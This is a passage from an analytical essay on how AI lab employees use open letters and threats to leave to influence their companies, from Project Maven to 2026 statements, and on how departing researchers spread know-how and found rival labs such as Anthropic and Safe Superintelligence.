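At Lab A, five people sign immediately. Ten more sign once they see five signatures, which brings the count to 15. That is enough for the next 20 people, and the count then goes from 35 to 65 to 100. Lab B is the same, except that five of the ten people who would have signed after seeing five signatures wait for 20 instead. The count there stops at 10, because everyone else is waiting for at least 15.

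The average threshold is 33.5 at Lab A and 34.25 at Lab B, so Lab B's researchers are hardly more reluctant to sign. The 10 signatures at Lab B don't mean that the other 90 people were content. Everyone at Lab A signed, but 35 of them did so only after 65 colleagues had, so they may not have felt strongly. Organisers can make a letter less likely to stall by collecting names privately before they publish it, letting people sign anonymously, or finding them other jobs.

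### Five letters from 2018 to 2026

| Letter | Demand | Signers | Threat to leave | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Maven, 2018 | Google should cancel a drone contract and never build warfare technology | 3,000 to 4,000, including dozens of senior engineers | None, but about a dozen people resigned | Google did not renew the contract |
| OpenAI staff letter, November 2023 | The board should reinstate Sam Altman and resign | 747 of 770 staff, including top executives | Yes, to join Microsoft | Altman returned and most of the directors who had dismissed him left |
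| Right to Warn, June 2024 | Labs should let staff raise safety concerns, in public if necessary | 13, mostly former employees | None | Labs and lawmakers have met some of the demands |
| We Will Not Be Divided, early 2026 | Google and OpenAI should refuse to let the Pentagon use their models for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous killing | Nearly 1,000, many of them anonymous | None | Both companies made deals with the Pentagon |
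| Pacing the Frontier, July 2026 | The US government should support work on tools for slowing AI | More than 1,200, including a chief executive and several chief scientists | None | Congress had passed no AI safety law by early December |

### Project Maven

In March 2018 the news site Gizmodo revealed that Google was helping the Defense Department analyse drone footage in a programme called Project Maven. Fortune (2018) reported that staff petitioned Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel it and to adopt a policy that neither Google nor its contractors would ever "build warfare technology". More than 3,000 people signed. Digital Trends' *Google reportedly plans to end involvement with Project Maven* gives a later figure of over 4,000, about one in 20 employees of Google's parent company at the time.

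Managers at first defended the contract. Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, tried to reassure employees at a companywide meeting, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *'The business of war'*. In May about a dozen people resigned. In June Google announced that it would not renew the contract and published its AI principles, which ruled out work on weapons. *Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield, 2020) adds that in October Google stopped bidding for JEDI, a large Pentagon cloud computing contract.

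The protest probably changed Google's decision, since managers were defending the contract until staff objected in large numbers. A dozen resignations did little damage by themselves, but they showed that some of the signers were prepared to leave. Still, the staff won less than they had asked for. Google kept the power to rewrite its principles and did so in 2025.

Google employees had to organise again for each new project they opposed. In August 2018 they learned that the company was secretly developing a censored search engine for China, and organised another letter. Two of them wrote anonymously that fighting one project at a time amounted to "unsustainable ethics whack-a-mole".

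### The letter that brought back Sam Altman

OpenAI's board dismissed Altman on Friday 17 November 2023. By Monday nearly 500 employees had signed a letter to the directors, which Neowin's *Over half of OpenAI's employees may quit unless the board leaves* prints in full. By the end of that day 747 out of 770 had signed, or 97%, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). The signers included Mira Murati, whom the board had just made interim chief executive, and Ilya Sutskever, who had voted to dismiss Altman.

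The signers wanted the whole board to resign after appointing two new independent directors and reinstating Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, whom it had removed as a director. Otherwise, they wrote, they might resign and join a new Microsoft subsidiary that the two men would run. Microsoft had told the signers it had jobs for everyone. In the threshold model, an offer like this works by reducing what each signer could lose. If the researcher stood to lose $40,000 instead of $400,000, she would need only 9 colleagues to go first.

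According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of reporting by the journalist Keach Hagey, Murati and other OpenAI executives gave the directors 30 minutes to explain Altman's dismissal or resign, and said the executive team would quit if they did neither.

Helen Toner, one of the four directors who dismissed Altman, gave the board's reasons in 2024. She said he had for years withheld information from the board, misrepresented what was happening at the company and in some cases lied. She also said the directors had learned about the launch of ChatGPT on Twitter. *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* (Hetzner, 2024) also reports her claim that Altman lied to other directors to get her off the board after she co-wrote a paper that rated Anthropic's approach to safety above OpenAI's.

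Several of those involved testified in 2026 at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit, which accused OpenAI's leaders of abandoning its founding purpose. Toner attributed Altman's dismissal to "a pattern of behavior" involving his honesty and resistance to oversight, rather than to a single cause. Sutskever confirmed that he had written a memo to the board accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying". Altman rejected this and told the court that he was honest and trustworthy (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). The jury found for OpenAI (KTVU, 2026, *Live updates*), but Musk's case did not depend on whether the directors had been right to dismiss Altman.

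Some of the complaints concerned safety procedures. In *OpenAI #12*, Mowshowitz lists those that Hagey reported. Altman allegedly said that a joint safety board had approved three improvements to GPT-4, but Toner found that it had approved only one. Microsoft also allegedly tested GPT-4 in India without the safety board's approval, which is probably what Daniel Kokotajlo complained about in 2024. Mowshowitz sides strongly with the directors, but he too concludes that they acted because of ordinary misconduct by a chief executive, not fear of a particular AI system.

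WilmerHale, a law firm hired by a committee of the new board, reached a similar conclusion about the motives of the directors who dismissed Altman after reviewing more than 30,000 documents and interviewing dozens of people. In the summary OpenAI published, the firm attributed the dismissal to a loss of trust, not to concerns about product safety or the pace of development. It found that the directors had acted within their discretion, but hastily and without letting Altman respond, and that his conduct "did not mandate removal".

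The directors were therefore trying to keep their ability to supervise the company, not to stop a dangerous model. They could not supervise it if its chief executive misled them. According to Piedmont Exedra, Tasha McCauley, another of the four, testified that she increasingly doubted whether the nonprofit board was exercising meaningful oversight just as the stakes for safety were rising. If the directors' account is accurate, the staff defeated an attempt to enforce the mission, even though nobody had broken a specific promise about safety.

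The staff who signed also appealed to the mission. They wrote that the board had undermined it, had never provided written evidence for its allegations, and had told managers that allowing the company to be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". A director could defend that remark, because OpenAI's Charter puts humanity's interests ahead of the company's. But it was alarming to people who had spent years building the company, especially from a board that had just dismissed their chief executive without explaining why.

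The board probably lost a lot of support by staying silent. According to Mowshowitz, the directors kept quiet partly to protect Murati, who had supplied much of their evidence. Employees had to decide whether to back a leader they knew without being able to examine the accusations against him. McCauley also testified that she had heard reports of Altman and Brockman phoning employees to say there had been "an evil coup".

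Some people who worried about safety signed for that reason. According to a report on Sarkari Forms, Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety and policy at OpenAI, told the jury she had feared that most of her colleagues would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she thought would care even less about safety. Sutskever said he had signed to try to keep the company from being destroyed. Both gave these reasons more than two years later, but the reasons make sense given what they knew at the time. Microsoft had offered everyone a job, so keeping Altman out might have left the board in charge of a company with no employees.

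OpenAI's staff also had a financial reason to want Altman back. A tender offer was under way in which investors led by Thrive Capital would buy employees' shares at a price that valued the company at $86 billion. Fortune (2023) judged the deal "as good as dead" without Altman. By the Saturday after his dismissal, three former employees who had planned to sell told The Information that they expected the sale to collapse or the price to fall. When Altman returned, the sale was back on track (Heeter and Clark, *Thrive-Led OpenAI Tender to Continue After Altman Returns*).

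Current and former OpenAI employees called the threat to join Microsoft a bluff, according to a Business Insider report that Sohail cites in *Most OpenAI Employees Did Not Want To Work For Microsoft*. Microsoft's promise to match their pay was only verbal, and one employee doubted that it would cover the equity they would lose. A typical package at OpenAI included about $2 million in equity over four years. Another employee said that Altman was not the best chief executive but that millions of dollars were at stake.

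The share sale gave employees a reason to want the letter to succeed, but less reason to sign it themselves. One signature among 747 hardly affects the outcome, so an employee who cared only about the money could have left the signing to others. Social pressure explains why such employees would sign anyway, and some employees told Business Insider that they had felt it. Once most colleagues had signed, not signing was riskier, because Altman would probably return and only 23 names would be missing. The last few hundred signatures are therefore poor evidence of what those employees thought of Altman, the board or the mission.

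Altman returned four days after his dismissal. Of the four directors who had voted to dismiss him, only Adam D'Angelo kept his seat, and Altman rejoined the board the following March. The directors had the legal power to dismiss him, but they could not use it without losing the company they were supposed to supervise. Toner and McCauley later concluded that self-governance "cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives".

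The same problem could arise at Anthropic, because a trust can protect a mission from shareholders more easily than from staff, particularly when the staff are shareholders too. The directors elected by Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can in principle act against the wishes of managers and investors. But if they dismissed a popular chief executive, they would face employees who had valuable shares to protect and could easily find work elsewhere.

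The episode shows that a large majority of a lab's employees can overrule the people appointed to guard its mission, and that they may do so for a mixture of principle, fear and money. It doesn't show that joint threats always work against a mission, because the same letter would have defended the mission if the directors had been the ones abandoning safety.

### The Right to Warn

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Kokotajlo, published an open letter called *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked the labs to stop using non-disparagement terms to suppress criticism about risks, to set up an anonymous way of reporting concerns, and to support a culture of open criticism. They also asked them not to punish employees who went public with confidential information about risks after other routes had failed.

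The 13 signatories could not threaten to leave together, because most of them had already left. The four current OpenAI employees all signed anonymously, which suggests they thought the risk was still high. The group had eminent supporters, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

The letter probably deserves little credit for what followed. OpenAI had already announced an anonymous whistleblower hotline in March and dropped most of its non-disparagement terms in May, after the outcry over its exit contracts. Anthropic and California's legislature later adopted protections that resemble some of the letter's demands. Nobody has fully met the most ambitious demand, the right to disclose confidential information publicly when other routes fail, though EU law now allows it in some cases.

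### We Will Not Be Divided

In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, threatened to label the company a supply chain risk. Employees of Google and OpenAI responded with an open letter urging their own leaders to refuse the same demands.

Google and OpenAI employees who signed an open letter argued that the government was exploiting each company's fear that a rival would agree first, and that this could work only while employees did not know "where the others stand", according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits*. The organisers, who did not work for any AI company, checked that every signer was an employee but let people hide their names. About half did, according to Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open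 letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*.

The letter spread quickly at first. Lee (2026) counted 176 signers from Google and 47 from OpenAI, Engadget counted over 450 soon afterwards, and TechRadar put the total at almost a thousand. Even if every signer had worked at Google, which had about 187,000 employees, they would have made up only about 0.5% of its staff.

Altman told his employees that OpenAI would draw the same red lines as Anthropic. But within hours after Anthropic's talks with the Pentagon collapsed, OpenAI made its own deal, and Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had seemingly accepted terms Anthropic had rejected. Dario Amodei called OpenAI's approach "safety theater". Some Google and OpenAI employees later signed, in a personal capacity, a court brief supporting Anthropic's legal challenge.

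The signers were right that the problem was each company's fear of losing business to the others. They showed both companies that some employees at each firm agreed with some at the other, but this did not bind either company. OpenAI could still take the contract, and it knew of no group of employees who had promised to leave if it did.

### Pacing the Frontier

*Pacing the Frontier*, a statement that staff published in July 2026, had much more senior support. Its signers included Amodei, several of Anthropic's other founders, and the chief scientists of OpenAI, Meta AI and Thinking Machines. Jan Leike, who had resigned from OpenAI over safety two years earlier, signed alongside executives from the company. The website listed 1,171 employees as signers, and the total soon passed 1,200.

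The signers warned that AI companies might be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then advance too fast for people to understand or control. They asked the US government to support international work on technical and political ways to control the pace of the most advanced AI development. They did not ask any lab to slow down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many signers, said "they don't want a pause" but wanted the option later, according to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*.

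Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that Altman told reporters OpenAI had helped shape the wording. With executives among the signers and a company helping to write the text, the statement was closer to joint lobbying than to a protest. An employee takes little risk by signing something the chief executive has signed, so the number of names is weaker evidence of how strongly people felt than it was in the Maven case. Some of the personal comments are more informative. Leo Gao of OpenAI, for example, compared the expected surge in AI capabilities to "a runaway nuclear chain reaction".

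The executives' signatures are a different kind of useful evidence, because the people best placed to know how fast their companies' models are improving publicly agreed that the world might need to slow that progress. Having signed, they will also find it harder to oppose tools for slowing it when a government proposes them.

Whether this agreement can change what the labs do depends on what each lab wants. Axios describes their situation as a prisoner's dilemma. In a true prisoner's dilemma, each lab does better by racing no matter what its rivals do, so only an enforceable agreement will slow them down. But a lab might prefer to go slower as long as its rivals did too. It would then be like a worker in the threshold model, who signs once enough colleagues have, and it would help to know what the other labs think. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, said he had signed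 because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" about the possible need to coordinate. He also wanted labs to start designing coordination mechanisms without waiting for the government.

Employees could have asked for more from their own companies. Nolan reports that several outside safety experts thought the attack on Hugging Face that month might have reached the risk level at which OpenAI had promised to pause development, though OpenAI had not confirmed whether it did. Altman said the attack had led OpenAI to pause its model training, so a lab can evidently stop for a while without an international agreement. Employees could have written a letter asking OpenAI to explain how it was applying its own rule. That would have tested the company's promise, but fewer executives would probably have signed.

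The labs kept training more powerful models without contradicting anything their leaders had signed. Supporters can reasonably reply that a modest request was the only one likely to unite people from competing labs, and that the tools would make a later slowdown more credible.

### Why Google's staff lost the power they had in 2018

In 2019 Demis Hassabis advised AI researchers to "vote with their feet" if they disagreed with a company's aims, since researchers were scarce. Belfield began with this advice and asked whether it would continue to hold. He defined bargaining power as the ability to harm the other side for refusing a deal while avoiding or withstanding harm oneself. He judged that AI workers had a lot of bargaining power, using five factors from research on labour relations.

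| Factor | Belfield's view in 2020 | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The employer's products | Helpful, since companies such as Google depend on consumers' goodwill | Consumers still matter, but the US government can also punish a lab that refuses to work with it |
| The structure of bargaining | Unhelpful, because few workers have unions and many have signed confidentiality agreements | Similar, apart from some new legal protection for whistleblowers |
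| Reliance on skilled staff | Helpful, because replacements are hard to find | Still helpful, although AI now writes much of the labs' code |
| Supply of and demand for workers | Helpful, but more graduates could weaken it | Labs compete fiercely for the best researchers |
| Commitment to collective action | Fairly strong, with an uncertain future | Weaker on military work |

Belfield considered the last two factors the most uncertain. When he wrote, estimates of the number of AI specialists ranged from about 22,000 to 300,000, and universities were training many more. He also wondered whether the community would stay as united now that it was larger and no longer met at the same small conferences. A small British survey he cited found that 16% of people in AI had left a company over products they thought might harm society, compared with 5% of all technology workers.

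Scarcity alone does not seem to give researchers influence over their employer. Meta's offers in 2025 suggest that the best researchers had become even scarcer since 2018, but Google's staff did not stop a classified military agreement in 2026. On 27 April 2026, more than 560 of them published a letter urging Pichai to refuse such work. ICTbusiness' *Google Employees Sign Letter Against Military AI Use* reports that over 20 directors, vice-presidents and senior DeepMind researchers signed. Google signed its agreement with the Pentagon at 4 p.m. the same day, according to Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026).

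Google's deal with the government allowed use for "any lawful government purpose". The Next Web describes the deal's limits on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons as advisory, and says the government can ask Google to adjust its safety settings. *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) contrasts the deal with Project Maven and finds that the staff's leverage now appears limited.

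Part of the explanation is that fewer people protested. The nearly 600 signers made up about 0.3% of Google's workforce, compared with roughly 5% in 2018. But many of the later signers were AI researchers, who are harder to replace than the average employee, so the loss of bargaining power was smaller than the fall in these percentages. *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action* (Reis, 2025) also finds signs of less resistance to military work in recent years, though mainly in sources outside academic journals.

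The letter also came too late. In 2018 staff had about two months between their petition and Google's decision on renewal, which was long enough for more people to sign and for some to resign. In 2026 managers signed the contract within hours of the letter's publication, so even staff who would have joined after seeing only a few colleagues' names had little time to see them.

Refusing the government had also become riskier. By April it had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, so Google's managers had seen what could happen to a company that said no. They also knew that OpenAI had already made a deal. Belfield's framework can account for this, because employees' bargaining power depends on what managers stand to lose by giving in to them as well as by refusing them. But he focused on the power of employees and consumers, and did not anticipate that a customer, in this case the government,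 would threaten the company.

Belfield also suggested that employees might act as a veto player, a group that must agree before anything changes. The Pentagon contract shows that Google's staff had no veto over military work in general. They may still have some influence over work on specific weapons, which is mainly what Belfield had in mind. In February 2026 Google withdrew from a $100 million contest to develop drone swarms after an internal ethics review, The Next Web reports. Nothing published shows whether fear of a staff revolt affected that review.

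A credible threat may matter more than a long list of names. In April 2018, 50 researchers announced a boycott of KAIST, a South Korean university, because one of its centres was working with an arms manufacturer. KAIST soon promised not to work on autonomous weapons, though this may have been a small concession. Nearly all of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave in 2023 and got their chief executive back. The signers of the 2026 letters on military work made no comparable threat, although Anthropic had refused the Pentagon's terms and was hiring quickly. Any of them could apply there alone, but a joint threat would have required hundreds of people to commit before knowing whether the others would follow.

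## New labs founded by leavers and the spread of know-how

A researcher who leaves a lab is not allowed to take its code, data or documents, but her next employer can benefit from her experience even if she never reveals a written secret.

Much of that experience is knowledge of what failed. Suppose a lab tests 20 changes to its training method at $1 million each, and three help. It may publish the three, but it has little reason to tell anyone about the other 17. A researcher who remembers them can save a new employer up to $17 million by advising against testing changes that look promising but didn't help.

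Few people have experience of large training runs, because a run can occupy thousands of chips for months and even a rich lab attempts only a few at full size. If the model suddenly gets worse halfway through, staff have to decide quickly whether to wait, return to an earlier saved version or change the data. Someone who has seen the problem before will probably choose better than someone who has only read about it.

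Researchers who leave also bring colleagues. People who have worked together know whose judgment to trust, so a group that moves together can start work sooner than the same number of strangers. The founders of Thinking Machines brought colleagues from OpenAI, and when some of the group returned to OpenAI, others soon followed.

### What companies gain by hiring

Economists cannot observe know-how directly, so they often study patents. When an inventor changes jobs, her new employer may start to cite the patents she filed at the old one. *Recruiting for Ideas* (Singh and Agrawal, 2010) compared citations of such patents before and after the move with citations of similar patents whose inventors had not moved. The comparison needed citations from before the move because companies tend to hire people whose work they already use.

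After the move, the hiring company's use of the recruit's earlier inventions rose by about 202%. But the recruit accounted for almost half of the increase, and her share hardly fell over time. When Singh and Agrawal also excluded her collaborators, the rest of the company accounted for only a third of the increase. If AI labs are similar, much of the know-how a lab gains from a recruit stays with her, and the lab loses it if she leaves.

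Song, Almeida and Wu (2003), in *Learning-by-Hiring*, studied engineers who moved from American companies to foreign ones. The engineers were more likely to transfer knowledge when their expertise was far from what the new employer already knew, and when they worked outside its core business. By this reasoning, a researcher who leaves OpenAI would spread less know-how by joining Anthropic, which already has most of it, than by joining a company that has never trained a frontier model.

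Wang, Feng and Sun (2025), in *AI Spillover is Different*, searched about 460 million American job records from 2010 to 2023 for AI-related keywords and found about 1.2 million AI workers. Of the 3,502 US-listed companies they examined, 2,189 had hired AI workers from other employers.

They calculated an "AI pool" for each company, which was the average share of AI workers at the employers it had recruited from, weighted by the number of recruits from each. A company that hired six AI workers from an employer with 1% AI staff and four from an employer with 0.5% would have a pool of 0.8%. They then estimated how sales varied with the pool, allowing for each company's industry, materials, capital, and numbers of AI and other workers.

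In Wang and colleagues' main estimate, doubling the pool goes with about 0.35% more sales, or $35 million for a company with sales of $10 billion. Earlier studies of information technology (IT) workers in general found an effect four to six times as large, but IT workers made up about 2% of the workforce in those studies, while AI workers made up only 0.2% in this one. Wang and colleagues conclude that AI workers spread two to three times as much benefit as IT workers, relative to their numbers.

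Companies gained most when they hired from employers that ran many experiments or had what Wang and colleagues call flat hierarchies. Hiring from other employers with many AI workers brought little or no gain. When the researchers tested both traits together, only flatness still mattered. Their explanation is that staff at flat organisations do a wider range of work and learn more that is useful elsewhere.

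Their measure of flatness makes this explanation doubtful. They divide an employer's headcount by its number of job-title levels, which cannot exceed 12. An employer with 100,000 staff and 10 levels scores 10,000, while a start-up with 50 staff and five levels scores 10. The measure therefore mostly reflects size, and the result may simply mean that companies gain by hiring from large employers.

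Successful companies may also recruit more easily from the best places, which would produce the same pattern even if recruits taught them nothing. Wang and colleagues tried to rule this out, partly by using differences in how strictly American states enforce non-compete clauses. The estimated effects were in the same direction, but Wang and colleagues did not rely on their size.

The study is some evidence that AI know-how moves with people. It provides little evidence of how much a frontier lab gains from one researcher, because OpenAI and Anthropic were private companies and the study did not measure their sales. Sales are also a poor guide to how capable a lab's models are.

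### Apple's suit against OpenAI

Employees may take their skills to a competitor but not their employer's secrets, and companies disagree about what counts as a secret. In July 2026 Apple sued OpenAI, its hardware business io and two former Apple employees. Apple's *Complaint for Trade Secret Misappropriation and Breach of Contract* (2026) alleges that one of them, the engineer Chang Liu, kept a work laptop and downloaded dozens of confidential hardware files after joining OpenAI. It also alleges that Tang Tan, a former Apple vice-president who is now OpenAI's chief hardware officer, told applicants still working at Apple to bring "actual parts" to their interviews.

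OpenAI and the two men deny the allegations. OpenAI countersued on 27 November, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI countersues Apple for stealing trade secrets* (2026). OpenAI accused Apple of getting confidential plans by rehiring someone who had spent six months at OpenAI, which Apple denies. OpenAI also said that 400 people had left Apple to join it and that Apple wanted to frighten others out of leaving.

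Mark Lemley, a Stanford law professor, said in Reuters' *Apple sues OpenAI, two former employees for trade secrets theft* (2026) that California allows a company to hire hundreds of a competitor's employees. He added that it would be a problem if OpenAI was using documents the recruits had taken.

The dispute is about consumer devices rather than AI models. In September 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI sued OpenAI over something closer to the frontier labs' main business, alleging that OpenAI had hired two engineers and a finance executive to obtain xAI's secrets, as Brittain (2025) reports in *Musk’s xAI Accuses Rival OpenAI of Stealing Trade Secrets*. Suits like these can deter people from copying files, but they can do much less about a recruit who remembers which experiments failed, because it is hard to show where her advice came from.

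### Why disagreements produce new companies

Some leavers start a company in the same industry as their old employer, which economists call a spin-off. Klepper and Thompson (2009), in *Disagreements and Intra-industry Spinoffs*, examined leading spin-offs in cars, semiconductors and lasers. Many founders had argued for an idea their employer rejected. At the laser maker Spectra-Physics, for example, a research manager saw more promise in miniature lasers than the company did. He left with an engineer, and they helped start Uniphase, which succeeded with lasers for hand-held scanners.

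A company founded after a disagreement can also go on to have disagreements of its own. Eight of Shockley's top employees left after a dispute and formed Fairchild Semiconductor in 1957, and Fairchild later produced 24 spin-offs, including Intel. In many innovative industries at least a fifth of new companies were spin-offs, and these usually did better than other start-ups.

Klepper and Thompson explain this with a model. A company has to choose a strategy, x, without knowing the best one, θ (theta). Its value is

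v = A − (x − θ)²

where A is what it would be worth with the best strategy. Each manager estimates θ from imperfect information, and the company adopts a weighted average of their estimates, in which influential managers count for more. If a manager's own estimate differs from the company's strategy by Δ (delta), she expects its mistake to cost Δ². She leaves to start her own company once

Δ² ≥ k

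where k is the cost of starting one.

Suppose the strategy is the percentage of computing power that a lab gives to safety research, and the model measures value in millions of dollars. Four managers favour 10% and a fifth favours 40%. If all five count equally, the lab chooses 16%. That is 24 points below what the fifth manager wants, so she thinks the mistake costs $576 million, and she leaves if she can start a company for $400 million. If she had 40% of the influence instead of 20%, the lab would choose 22%, she would put the cost at $324 million, and she would stay, which in Hirschman's terms means that stronger voice prevents her exit.

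Managers who trusted each other's information would end up agreeing. To explain why the dispute lasts, Klepper and Thompson assume in their model that the dissenter is better informed and that her colleagues fail to recognise it. They admit that the success of spin-offs is then "virtually built into the model". A real dissenter may be overconfident rather than better informed, and she would still leave.

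They suggest that spin-offs are good for society, because ideas can survive managers who fail to see their merit, and that limiting non-compete clauses may be wise. But they deliberately leave out competition between the new company and the old one. That omission matters far more for AI, if competition leads labs to neglect safety, than for the car industry, where buyers usually benefit from competition.

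### The founding of Anthropic

Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice-president of research, left in December 2020. Six of his OpenAI colleagues co-founded Anthropic with him. Daniela Amodei, his sister, had run safety and policy, and Jack Clark had been policy director. Tom Brown was the lead author of the paper on GPT-3, then OpenAI's most capable model. Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish had helped discover scaling laws, formulas that predict how much a model improves with more data and computing power. Chris Olah studied what happens inside neural networks.

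They therefore took with them the know-how that is hard to learn from a paper, and they were already used to working as a team. OpenAI had published the scaling laws and a long description of GPT-3, but only a few organisations could have trained such a model at the time.

Both sides were polite about the split in public. OpenAI said that Amodei and several colleagues were planning a project that would probably focus more on research and less on products. Amodei wished OpenAI well and said both sides shared the goal of safe AGI.

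He later gave fuller reasons. In a 2023 interview he said that a group inside OpenAI had believed strongly that models would keep improving with more computing power, and that making them bigger was not enough without work on safety. In 2024 he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that he had not left because of OpenAI's deal with Microsoft. He said it was unproductive to argue with someone else's vision, and better to leave with people you trust and carry out your own. By 2025 he was saying that a company's leaders had to be honest and sincere, or the people working for them would be contributing to something bad.

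These explanations are compatible, but they became harsher as the two companies became competitors, which gave Amodei a commercial reason to question the character of OpenAI's leaders. He also had reasons to be tactful in 2020, when he was leaving friends behind. Former directors' later accusations about Sam Altman's honesty make the harsher explanation more believable, although they mostly concern events after Amodei left. He did not point to a single broken promise. His case fits Klepper and Thompson's model well, because he had strong views on strategy and someone else had the final say.

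Anthropic raised $124 million in May 2021 and said it would research how to make large AI systems more reliable, easier to steer and easier to understand. In a March 2023 statement of its views on safety, it said it had trained the first version of its model Claude in spring 2022 and had chosen to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. It also said it generally did not publish research on capabilities because it did not want to speed up their progress.

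OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and Anthropic released Claude the following March. Within weeks, the news site TechCrunch reported that Anthropic was telling investors that it would build a model ten times as capable as the best then available, and that the companies with the best models in 2025 and 2026 might be too far ahead for anyone to catch. Amazon and Google soon invested billions of dollars in Anthropic.

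In March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3, which beat OpenAI's GPT-4 on many standard tests. Some people who had understood that Anthropic would not push the frontier of AI capabilities felt misled. The 2023 statement did not promise this, though their impression was understandable. Little more than three years after its founders left OpenAI to do research, Anthropic was competing with OpenAI for customers and to build the best model.

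### Is a careful lab at the frontier better than none?

Anthropic's defence starts from the belief that somebody will build very powerful AI whether or not Anthropic does. If so, abstaining would leave the work to companies that care less about the danger. Some safety research also requires the most capable models, because weaker ones do not yet behave in the ways researchers fear. A leading lab can show competitors that safety is affordable, and governments are more likely to listen to it. Anthropic sells products to fund this work.

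One objection to Anthropic's founding is that it added a competitor to a race. OpenAI's 2018 Charter warned that a competitive race near AGI might leave no time for adequate safety precautions, so it promised that OpenAI would stop competing with a careful project that was about to build AGI. Anthropic's founders could have tried to make OpenAI more careful, but instead they created a rival with much of the same expertise.

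An invented example shows what the disagreement depends on. Suppose that, without the new lab, whichever company first builds dangerously capable AI has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe. The careful lab has a 40% chance of getting there first, and if it does, its chance of causing one is 10%. The overall risk falls to

0.4 × 10% + 0.6 × 20% = 16%

But suppose the extra competition makes every lab hurry and adds r percentage points to each one's risk. The total is 16% + r, so the new lab helps only if r is below 4 points. If the other labs also copy its safety practices and cut their own risk from 20% to 15%, the new lab helps as long as r is below 7 points. Nobody has measured r, so people who agree about everything else can still reach opposite conclusions about whether the new lab helps.

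Anthropic's defenders reply that r is small, because the race would have happened anyway. By April 2022, Google had trained a much larger language model than GPT-3 without Anthropic's founders, and OpenAI, not Anthropic, released ChatGPT. This argument is persuasive about the start of the race but less so about its pace since then, because a company that overtakes its rivals gives them a reason to hurry.

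They can also point to the spread of safety policies. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. OpenAI published a comparable framework that December, and Google DeepMind did so in May 2024. Anthropic probably deserves some credit, but the British government was also pressing the labs for such policies before its AI safety summit in November 2023. Rivals can also copy a weaker policy, and Anthropic has since weakened its own.

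The founders of any new lab can argue that they must be at the cutting edge of capabilities to influence what happens. OpenAI made a version of this argument in its Charter, and Amodei and his colleagues then left to start their own lab. Researchers who lose trust in Anthropic could do the same, and each group might sincerely believe that it is more careful than the last. The high cost of chips limits how often this can happen, but it favors founders who can raise money, whether or not they are careful.

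The defence therefore depends on Anthropic being considerably safer than its competitors and staying so under pressure. Outsiders have some evidence for this, such as its refusal of the Pentagon's terms despite the real commercial risk. There is also evidence against it, including its researchers' admission that it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Anthropic has probably increased both the amount of safety research and the speed of the race, and the evidence does not show which effect is larger.

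### Safe Superintelligence, and leavers who stopped building frontier models

Ilya Sutskever tried to avoid commercial pressure altogether. In June 2024 he founded Safe Superintelligence with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy, and said it would release no products until it had built a safe superintelligence. Thompson and Chen point out in *Disagreements, Employee spinoffs and the Choice of Technology* that some founders leave to continue an old idea their employer is abandoning. Sutskever arguably did this, since OpenAI had also begun as a research lab with no products.

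A lab with no customers has less reason to rush a release, and competitors cannot study a model it hasn't released. But Safe Superintelligence said it planned to advance capabilities as fast as possible while keeping safety ahead, so it is a capabilities lab as well as a safety lab. Its secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to check whether safety is ahead.

Despite its promise, the company still needs money, and it raised about $3 billion from investors within a year. Its know-how can also leave with its staff. Axios notes that Gross, who went to Meta in 2025, had been the company's chief executive. In November that year, Sutskever said he might change the plan, partly because he saw value in letting the world see powerful AI before it was finished.

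Other leavers stopped building frontier models. Paul Christiano, who had led work on aligning language models at OpenAI, left in 2021 and founded a nonprofit, the Alignment Research Center. Beth Barnes, another former OpenAI researcher, built a team there that tested GPT-4 for dangerous abilities before its release. That team became METR, which later investigated the Hugging Face attack. In 2024 Christiano became head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute. Geoffrey Irving, who had worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, joined its British counterpart.

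Some people who left labs used what they had learned there to examine labs from outside. An evaluator who has trained models knows which tests a company could easily pass without being safe. But she may still need the company's permission to test its models, so she can lose influence if it withdraws access.

| What the leaver does next | Example | Likely effect on capabilities | Likely effect on safety |
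|---|---|---|---|
| Starts a frontier lab | Anthropic's founders | Adds a capable competitor | Adds a safety team and perhaps better standards |
| Does capabilities research at a rival | Barret Zoph, who returned to OpenAI | Helps the rival improve | Little direct effect |
| Does safety research at a rival | Jan Leike, who joined Anthropic | Smaller, but not zero | Continues the work with a new employer |
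| Tests models independently | Beth Barnes of METR | Little | Gives outsiders information |
| Works for government | Geoffrey Irving in Britain | Little | Gives officials expertise |
| Leaves the field | Mrinank Sharma, who hoped to study poetry | None | None, apart from any public warning |

The categories overlap most for safety researchers who join another frontier lab. Christiano and Amodei helped develop training from human feedback partly to make AI do what people want. The method later made ChatGPT pleasant to use and helped start the commercial race. A safety researcher can therefore spread capabilities without intending to, especially if her work makes a model more useful to customers.

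### What an estimate of the net effect would need

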